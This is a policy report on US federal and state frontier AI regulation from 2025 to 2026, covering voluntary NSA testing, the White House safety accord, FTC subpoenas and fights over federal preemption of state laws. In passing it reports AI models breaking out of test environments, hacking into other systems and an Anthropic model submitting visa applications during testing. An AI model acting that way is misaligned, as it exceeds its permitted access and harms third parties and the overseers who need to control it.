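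In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center still tests American models by agreement, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That September the center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones.

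Kraus treats the similar renaming in Britain as part of a retreat from safety. Neither renaming released any company from a duty, but the American one shifted some of the institute's work toward competition with China.

### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, the plan that Trump's January order had called for. It described a race for global dominance in AI and called the technology "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan directed agencies to look for federal rules that hindered AI and repeal or revise them. It also directed them to consider a state's AI rules when giving out certain funds, an early step in the campaign against state laws that led to the executive order of December 2025.

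On China, the plan recommends tighter controls on chip exports, efforts to counter Chinese influence in international standards bodies, and tests of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. None of these measures would affect the safety of American models.

The same plan contains several proposals similar to the Biden administration's approach. It recommends research into how models work and how to control them, and federal evaluation of the most capable models for security risks. It also recommends that federally funded research institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. But the plan only makes recommendations to agencies, so by itself it neither added nor removed duties for developers.

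The White House asked the FTC to review its Biden-era cases for any that placed an undue burden on AI. The review led the agency to drop at least one duty. In December 2025, it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. The order had barred Rytr from offering a service for generating customer reviews, because people could use it to produce fake ones. It was binding, but it concerned consumer fraud at one small company and had little to do with frontier models.

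### Testing by invitation

Federal policy changed direction in June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits American leadership in AI partly to the country's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and sets up a federal process for examining powerful models before release.

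The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks, first runs classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. If the model passes a classified threshold, the NSA's director can designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can use it before the public to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

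A developer can decline at every stage. The order bars using this process to create mandatory licensing or require approval before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. That slightly overstates the change, because the center at NIST was already doing such work, but the June order brought in agencies with far more power and hacking expertise.

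Trump had pulled an earlier version of the executive order over concerns that it could harm American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House settled on 30, which shows that worries about competition can lead the government to scale back even a voluntary measure.

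Most of the leading developers took part. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that by late June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for review and the White House was pressing Meta to do the same. The administration finalized the framework in early August, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a test of hacking ability. It would therefore not necessarily catch a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a danger that Biden's reports had covered.

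Outsiders have had little chance to judge the tests. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Secrecy about who must meet what standard is harder to justify. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers serve as independent assessors and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. This would add time and cost, but the centers already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers.

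The government has also compelled a developer to act at least once. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This was a much heavier intervention than the reporting required under Biden's order, but it applied only to Anthropic and set no rule for other developers.

### A "morally binding" accord

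On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a safety accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder had attended a lunch there that day.

The document has two names. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, use "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", after Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Each company promised to take four steps:

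- put strong internal controls on its models, covering their capabilities, their alignment with what people intend, and the risk that they hack into other systems
- monitor internally whether those controls work
- have an independent external auditor assess them
- set up a committee of its board of directors to review the findings

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but announced no means of enforcing it. The signatories did acknowledge in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord to reporters as a start.

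At a separate event that day, however, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, which he expects to outdo the industrial revolution, and said the United States was "leading by a lot", according to Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*. A large lead is an odd argument against rules, because a country that is far ahead would lose less from a delay than one whose rival is close behind. Sacks had described a close race in 2025.

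The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the government should rely so much on companies to police themselves after that summer's hacking incidents. Shri Narayanan, a colleague at the university, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research.

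The accord became more specific in the following weeks. In early October, Trump named four officials to lead a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its vice chairs include FTC chair Andrew Ferguson. In its first action, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested, the task force told AI companies to report any rogue behavior and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

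The officials warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but attached no penalty. They planned a reporting system to warn the government early of breaches and hacks. When the task force formally met on October 15, it commissioned a report on AI risk and discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

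In early December, the six companies accepted a series of deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

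Under the accord's terms, the companies will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. Their audits could also be broader, because they assess whether the controls work, while an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework. But Illinois gives auditors a legal right to see documents and can fine a company that refuses to provide them. Under the accord, a company could wait until December 31 to hire an auditor and then share very little with it.

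### The FTC's subpoenas

The strongest legal pressure has come from the FTC. In mid-October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

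The FTC doesn't need an AI law for this, because its founding statute bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A company deceives its customers if it makes a misleading claim that matters to them, for example that its safeguards keep models inside a test environment when its own staff know otherwise. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. After the incidents of 2026, deception looks easier to argue than unfairness, because the known victims were mostly organizations whose systems the models entered, rather than people who had bought a chatbot.

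This could also make the accord legally enforceable. If a company publicly promises an independent audit and then doesn't have one, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. Ferguson would be well placed to bring such a case because he helps lead the body that negotiated the deadlines.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind. Instead, it usually obtains an order that requires changes, often for 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Such an order could still be costly, and Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant expense and changes to how it designs its models. By early December the FTC had not announced a complaint against either company over the incidents.

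### A turn in practice more than in law

A company that began training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in February 2024 had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the weights and the results of its tests. A company that began the same training in February 2025 had no such duty. In late 2026, it can offer the finished model to the NSA for up to 30 days, hire an auditor and report its incidents to the task force, but no federal AI safety rule requires it to do any of these.

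Measured by binding duties, federal policy loosened in January 2025 and has not broadly tightened since. The order to Anthropic and the FTC's subpoenas come closest because both compel companies to act, but a subpoena requires a company to answer questions and does not yet require it to run its models more safely.

In 2025 the administration mostly removed or opposed oversight, but in 2026 it built a testing program inside its most secretive agencies, negotiated audits and began asking for incident reports, even as Trump continued to talk about winning. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from safety to security, meaning protection from cyberattacks and other outside threats. That describes the June order well but the accord less well, because the companies also promised to monitor whether their own models do what people intend.

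The change is easier to reverse than a statute because it depends on the president's wishes and the companies' consent. It also doesn't require developers to report incidents like those of July 2026. A developer that discovers its model has broken out of a test environment can still choose whether to tell the federal government, unless the FTC has already subpoenaed that information.

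## Can Washington override the state laws?

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a statute, but it had not done so by early December 2026. President Trump has tried other routes, including lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money. None has overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. Colorado repealed its AI Act, but its legislators had begun to back away from it before the federal government sued.

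### The legal routes

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides a state law when Congress says it does, when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. It is hard to argue that the state frontier laws conflict with federal law, because no federal statute covers the safety of frontier models.

A federal statute can set a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within seven days. If that were a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California's 15-day one would no longer matter in practice. If it were a ceiling, New York would lose its shorter deadline too.

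The federal government or a company can also ask a court to strike down a state law as unconstitutional. The First Amendment limits laws that force companies to speak, which could include some requirements to publish information. The Equal Protection Clause limits laws that treat people differently by race or sex. Courts also stop states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or excessively burdening interstate commerce. The burden argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. SB 53, like the pork law, applies the same rules to companies inside and outside California.

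Congress can attach conditions to federal money. In 1987 the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 the court ruled that threatening to withhold all of a state's Medicaid funding was coercion. A president has less freedom, because federal agencies generally cannot add conditions that Congress has not authorized.

Federal agencies can override state law through regulations if Congress has given them the authority. A policy statement is weaker because it only explains how an agency reads a statute, and a court may read it differently.

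An executive order instructs federal officials but cannot cancel a state law by itself, because neither the Constitution nor any statute gives the president that power. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, contrasts Trump's approach with the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress overrode state rules. SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after Trump signed his order against state AI laws.

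### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace them.

Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, but the Byrd rule bars provisions in such bills that have little to do with the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get around this by requiring states to comply with the moratorium if they wanted money from BEAD, a $42 billion broadband program.

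Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worked with Ted Cruz on the measure but opposed the final version, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). On July 1 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost.

Cruz tried again that September with a plan to "Prevent a Patchwork of Burdensome AI Regulation". Republican leaders also tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December. Trump signed his executive order a few days later.

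### The executive order of December 2025

Trump's order acknowledges that a lasting override needs Congress. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for legislation and directs officials to act against "the most onerous and excessive laws" in the meantime. It gave them several tasks:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
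- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of onerous state laws within 90 days.
- States on that list would lose access to part of the broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies were to consider making discretionary grants conditional on a state not passing or not enforcing such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
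- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

The grant conditions could put pressure on a state. If California applied for a three-year federal grant, the agency could ask it to sign a binding agreement not to enforce SB 53 during those three years. California could refuse the money, or argue in court that Congress never authorized such a condition.

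The FCC standard would be the most direct threat to SB 53, because SB 53 mostly requires reporting and disclosure. But the FCC regulates communications networks, and it is doubtful that Congress gave it authority over AI models. Its deadline also starts only when Commerce publishes its list. The FTC's theory fits the frontier laws poorly because they do not dictate what a model outputs. It fits anti-discrimination laws better. If such a law led a bank to adjust an accurate lending model to reduce a racial disparity, the administration could argue that the state had forced the bank to deceive.

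The order protects state laws on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI, but only from the legislative proposal that it asks White House advisers to write. The exceptions do not apply to the task force, the funding conditions or the agencies.

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Its members come from the Civil Division, the Solicitor General's office and the offices of senior Justice Department officials, according to CBS News. The order lets the task force challenge any state AI law that conflicts with federal policy, whether or not the law is on the Commerce list, although Baker Botts describes the list as a necessary first step before the task force can have any effect.

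In March 2026 the White House published proposals asking Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but preserve some state authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Two Democratic senators, Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz, responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the December order. Murphy's office said in *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium* that the aim was to keep states from losing federal funds for passing AI safeguards.

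### Federal duties in exchange for state powers

The next attempt came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use them, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

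Trahan's office said in a document that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call found that, in the bill itself, this was no different from preemption. The states would have lost their own laws, but their attorneys general could have enforced the federal replacement. It required large developers to publish frameworks much like those California requires, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. California's law, SB 53, allows $1 million per violation, so a month-long breach could have cost a company up to 30 times as much under the federal draft, unless a court counted each day as a separate violation of SB 53.

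The draft was also stricter than the state laws in what it counted as a critical safety incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft's definition did not require actual harm, so a developer might have had to report an attack like the one that hit Hugging Face a month later. But the definition left out deception by a model, which California's law covers.

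It would also have left many other state laws in place. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* lists laws on companion bots and generally applicable laws, such as those on consumer fraud, among those that would survive.

Critics objected mainly to the loss of state powers. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". The consumer group Public Citizen complained that oversight would pass to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to protect people from AI (*Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much state law.

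More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause, according to King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. Obernolte and Trahan gave way and, on July 23, introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would override state rules only on auditing, incident reporting and disclosures about catastrophic risk.

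The bill divided developers into tiers. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending over three years, would also need a framework and an outside auditor to confirm that it followed the framework. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would need a licensed organization to judge every six months whether its safety practices were adequate. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

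For the largest companies, this would be a harder test than the Illinois audit. In exchange, New York's new office would probably have been unable to use its own rules to require reports of near misses. King supports the bill but identifies a loophole in the tiers, which require both revenue and spending. A research company that had spent $12 billion but sold nothing would not count as large, so it would face only the basic duties.

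King quotes Bullock as calling the revised bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The sponsors still promised a single national standard. Rep. Jay Obernolte said it would help keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

By September, Senators Cruz, John Thune (the Republican majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a broader deal. Their draft would override state AI laws. It would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of unsafe ones. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, draws these terms from a Reuters report based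 on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The senators had not published a text, so it was unclear which state laws would survive.

Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed a duty of care and limits on releasing dangerous models. The Senate draft would apply versions of both nationwide but bar California from adding to them.

### The bills pending in December 2026

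Three major bills on frontier AI, counting one discussion draft, were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

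Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which she outlined on November 19, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organizations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The bill is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. Its emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but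 most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

| Proposal | Federal duties offered | State powers lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it 99-1 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Frameworks, audits and incident reports | Laws on developing models, for three years | Sponsors replaced its frontier part in July |
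| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Tiered audits, incident reports and emergency suspension | Rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models | Trahan revised it in November |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care and power to block releases | State AI laws, to an unpublished extent | No text by mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations and power to block, but no binding standards | No stronger laws | Pending |
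| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | No stronger laws | Pending |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing, binding standards and liability | No stronger laws | Discussion draft |

Over 18 months, the proposals came to offer more federal protection and take less power from the states, but they are still only proposals. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed by the end of this Congress in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, which makes a broad override less likely, but Trump could still veto a bill that left state laws in place.

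### Colorado's repeal

In his December order, Trump criticized only one state law by name, Colorado's AI Act (SB 24-205). It applied to AI used in decisions such as mortgage lending, university admissions and hiring. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, including unintended differences in how a system treats people by race or sex.

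Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI act in May 2024 but said he had reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on a new version, and in August 2025 they postponed the act to June 30, 2026. The technology industry and groups that wanted AI regulation both criticized it, according to ArcaMax, and by April 2026 legislators were preparing a third attempt to rewrite it.

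xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. It was the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, as PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) reported. By joining, the government could ask for a ruling in its own right, which it could not do by merely submitting its opinion.

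The Justice Department (2026) argued under the Equal Protection Clause that companies could prevent unintended differences between groups only by taking race and sex into account. It also objected that the act exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A senior official, Brett Shumate, added that "America's success in the AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation. But a duty to prevent discrimination would have raised the same constitutional question without competition from China. *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not tell Axios whether the suit was part of the task force's work.

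On April 27 a federal judge barred Colorado from enforcing the act for violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction (NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law*, 2026). The order was a limited defeat for the state because it did not settle whether the act was constitutional, and Colorado's attorney general had already agreed not to enforce the act against xAI in the meantime, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

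Colorado legislators then replaced the act with SB 26-189, which drops mandatory bias audits and disclosures and does not take effect until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026*. In July the Trump administration again singled out the old law in a proposal against state AI rules, although Colorado had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

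Colorado loosened its rules, first by delaying the act and then by repealing it. The original duties never took effect, but companies had a legal deadline and Colorado removed it. Federal pressure probably isn't the main explanation. Legislators postponed the act four months before Trump's order, and they were already planning to rewrite it when the Justice Department got involved. The lawsuit may have hurried them or weakened the final version, and the threat to broadband money may also have mattered. The older complaint was that the law was hard for businesses to apply, which has little to do with rivalry between countries.

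### Minnesota's nudification ban

Minnesota's legislators passed a ban on AI nudification in May 2026 by a combined vote of 197 to 1. The ban applies to anyone who controls a website, app or other software that lets users make nudified images, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI says the law makes a company liable even if it did not know about an image or intend users to make it. If so, Minnesota's law is stricter than the EU's, under which a company that takes reasonable steps to prevent misuse can usually avoid liability.

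xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a document that gives a court the government's views without making it a party. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that the department took no position on whether to block the law. It argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Nudification apps also produce images of children, so the December order's exception for child safety did not keep the administration from supporting a challenge to this kind of law.

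On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. He found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*). He also thought that a company facing irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue. xAI appealed the same day, and Frank then refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*).

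The ruling largely leaves open whether states may pass such laws. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes that Frank did not decide the First Amendment question. A higher court could still strike down the ban.

### Has anyone challenged SB 53?

Nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53 by early December 2026, though AI Law Wiki's *DOJ AI Litigation Task Force 2026* lists it among the laws that the task force was assessing. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a different law, AB 2013, which makes developers of generative AI disclose information about their training data. The company called that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

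That argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets. A First Amendment claim might be stronger. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California blocked parts of a state law that made social networks report how they defined and moderated hate speech and other disputed content. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to publish opinions about catastrophic risk. California could reply that the law requires facts about a company's own safety procedures, and that false claims about them would mislead customers.

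Developers may also see little reason to sue. The largest ones published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, and OpenAI has asked California to make the law stronger. The Justice Department can sue before any company does, but suing over a safety law soon after the incidents of July 2026 would have been awkward while the administration was asking developers for incident reports.

### The patchwork argument

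One argument for a national rule is that complying with many different state laws is expensive. A company that sells one model across the country could eventually face 50 sets of definitions, deadlines and forms. Trump's order says this is hardest on start-ups, which have fewer lawyers. King adds that contradictory rules could force a company to build separate products for different states. This has already happened to some degree. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI changed Grok in Minnesota before the September ruling.

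There is also a democratic objection to state laws, because if developers follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, legislators in Sacramento or Albany make rules for people in Texas who cannot vote them out. And the federal government is better placed to judge some of the dangers because it has classified intelligence and specialist hackers that no state can match.

These arguments apply to some state laws more than others. The frontier laws pose little threat to start-ups because their heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Colorado's act was a better example of the problem because it covered ordinary businesses that used AI to hire people or make loans. The frontier laws are also similar to one another. In July 2025, before any of the bills in California, New York and Michigan became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found several important overlaps between them, including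 published safety protocols.

Opponents of preemption also doubt that Congress would keep a national rule up to date. Carson calls state legislators a "backstop" who acted on technology while Congress stalled. If a federal ceiling contained a gap like the one in SB 53's definition of an incident, only Congress could close it. The three-year limit in the June draft would have reduced this risk, though AI can change a lot in three years.

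A strict national law would end the patchwork of state laws, and spare companies 50 sets of forms, just as well as a lenient one. Trump's order treats uniformity and leniency as a single aim by asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the 2025 moratorium would have ended the patchwork by leaving almost nothing in its place. The Senate draft shows that legislators can pursue uniformity without leniency, because it combines uniform rules with a duty of care and a power to block releases.

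The bills pending in December would instead set a federal floor. States could keep their stricter rules, so developers would still have to follow several sets. But those state rules would still protect the public if the federal regulator were weak or a later president stopped enforcing the federal law.

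## Why did these rules pass despite the rivalry?

Most of the rules passed because they required little of the few companies they covered, and because those companies could not avoid them without giving up large markets. Voters also favored safety rules, and the biggest developers came to accept common ones after California acted. Another explanation, that governments outside Washington feel less responsible for winning a race with China, fits the American states but not most other countries.

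A good explanation should also account for the governments that did nothing or loosened their rules.

### Low costs

In the United States, legislators largely adopted duties that leading developers already performed and dropped the rest, as we would expect if the rules passed because they added little burden. CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code and two sets of voluntary commitments, and found that the most demanding bills had failed while those that mirrored industry practice had become law. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly, promoted the act by writing that it would "not require many changes" at the vast majority of AI companies (quoted in Rinehart, 2025, *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*).

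Rinehart, a critic of the bill, tried to measure its cost by asking several leading AI models to read it and estimate the hours of work required. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, or about 0.1% of $500 million in revenue. That is small for a frontier developer, though Rinehart saw the wide range of estimates as a sign that the burden was unpredictable. The version he described also included regular audits that New York did not adopt.

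The European estimates are similar. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost for general-purpose models at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in each model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a $100 million model. The group wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to find low costs, but it based the figures on the European Parliament's proposal, the heaviest version then under discussion.

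Estimates for other AI systems are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of a system's total cost, and another estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system. If these figures are roughly right, the EU kept its cheaper rules on schedule and postponed its more expensive ones.

All these numbers are uncertain. The American Enterprise Institute calls compliance estimates for AI laws "notoriously unreliable", and a count of working hours leaves out what a company loses by delaying a model, which matters most in a race. Current practice may also be a misleading baseline. Developers publish safety frameworks, but CSIS cites a SaferAI rating in which the best company scored only 34% for the maturity of its risk management. A law that required good risk management, and not just a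 published account of it, could cost companies far more.

Few companies bear these costs so far, which also limits opposition. That may change. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Some of the rules don't fit this explanation. The Illinois audit goes beyond what developers were already doing, and California's second chatbot law limits how long children can use a product. Low cost also doesn't guarantee that a rule will last. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement even though it was probably cheap for companies that already tested their models.

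### Markets too large to leave

The political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the federal government did, and carmakers built cars that met them so they could sell in the state. Other states copied the rules, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standard to California's level. Once a company has paid to meet a strict standard, it gains if its competitors have to meet it too, so it may start to support the rule it once opposed.

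The legal scholar Anu Bradford made a related argument about the European Union in 2012, which she called the "Brussels effect". Companies often follow EU rules worldwide even when no other government has adopted them. According to Bradford, this happens under five conditions:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The government has the expertise and power to enforce its rules.
- It is willing to set strict ones.
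- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, as opposed to something that can, such as capital.
- Companies find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to make different versions.

The American states meet the first condition fairly well. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market but only about 20% of the population (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Dougherty does not report how they reached that estimate, but even half that share would be a lot of revenue to give up. The laws also largely meet the fourth condition. Crowell & Moring reads all three as covering any developer whose models people in the state can use, so OpenAI could not escape SB 53 by moving its headquarters to Texas.

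Frontier rules are more likely to spread through the market than limits on what a chatbot may do. Developers will usually run one safety program for the whole country, but they can easily change a product's features from place to place, as xAI did with Grok in Minnesota.

Market size only partly answers the argument that rivalry deters strict rules. A state with a large market need not fear losing its developers to a laxer one, but its rules could still slow them down and let a Chinese company that sells nothing in the state overtake them. Governments with large markets also don't always regulate. The United States is a bigger market than California, yet its federal government loosened its rules, while South Korea and Vietnam, which have much smaller markets, passed binding laws.

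CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains why American and European frontier rules look alike, because Biden's 2023 order came before most of them and many of the same people worked on rules on both sides of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and the report behind SB 53. CSIS calls this "coevolution". But the RAISE Act's sponsors did use the EU's code to argue for their bill. In August 2025, after companies had signed the code, Gounardes and Bores (2025) said in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that the signatures proved the industry's claims about unworkable safeguards had always been "a lie".

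### Evidence from pollution and labor

Economists and political scientists have looked for races to the bottom in other fields for decades, with mixed results. In a 1995 review of research on American manufacturing, Adam Jaffe and three colleagues found little evidence that environmental rules had done much harm to competitiveness. One reason was that compliance was a small part of most companies' costs. Konisky and Woods, however, found signs of a race to the bottom in how states enforced mining and air pollution rules.

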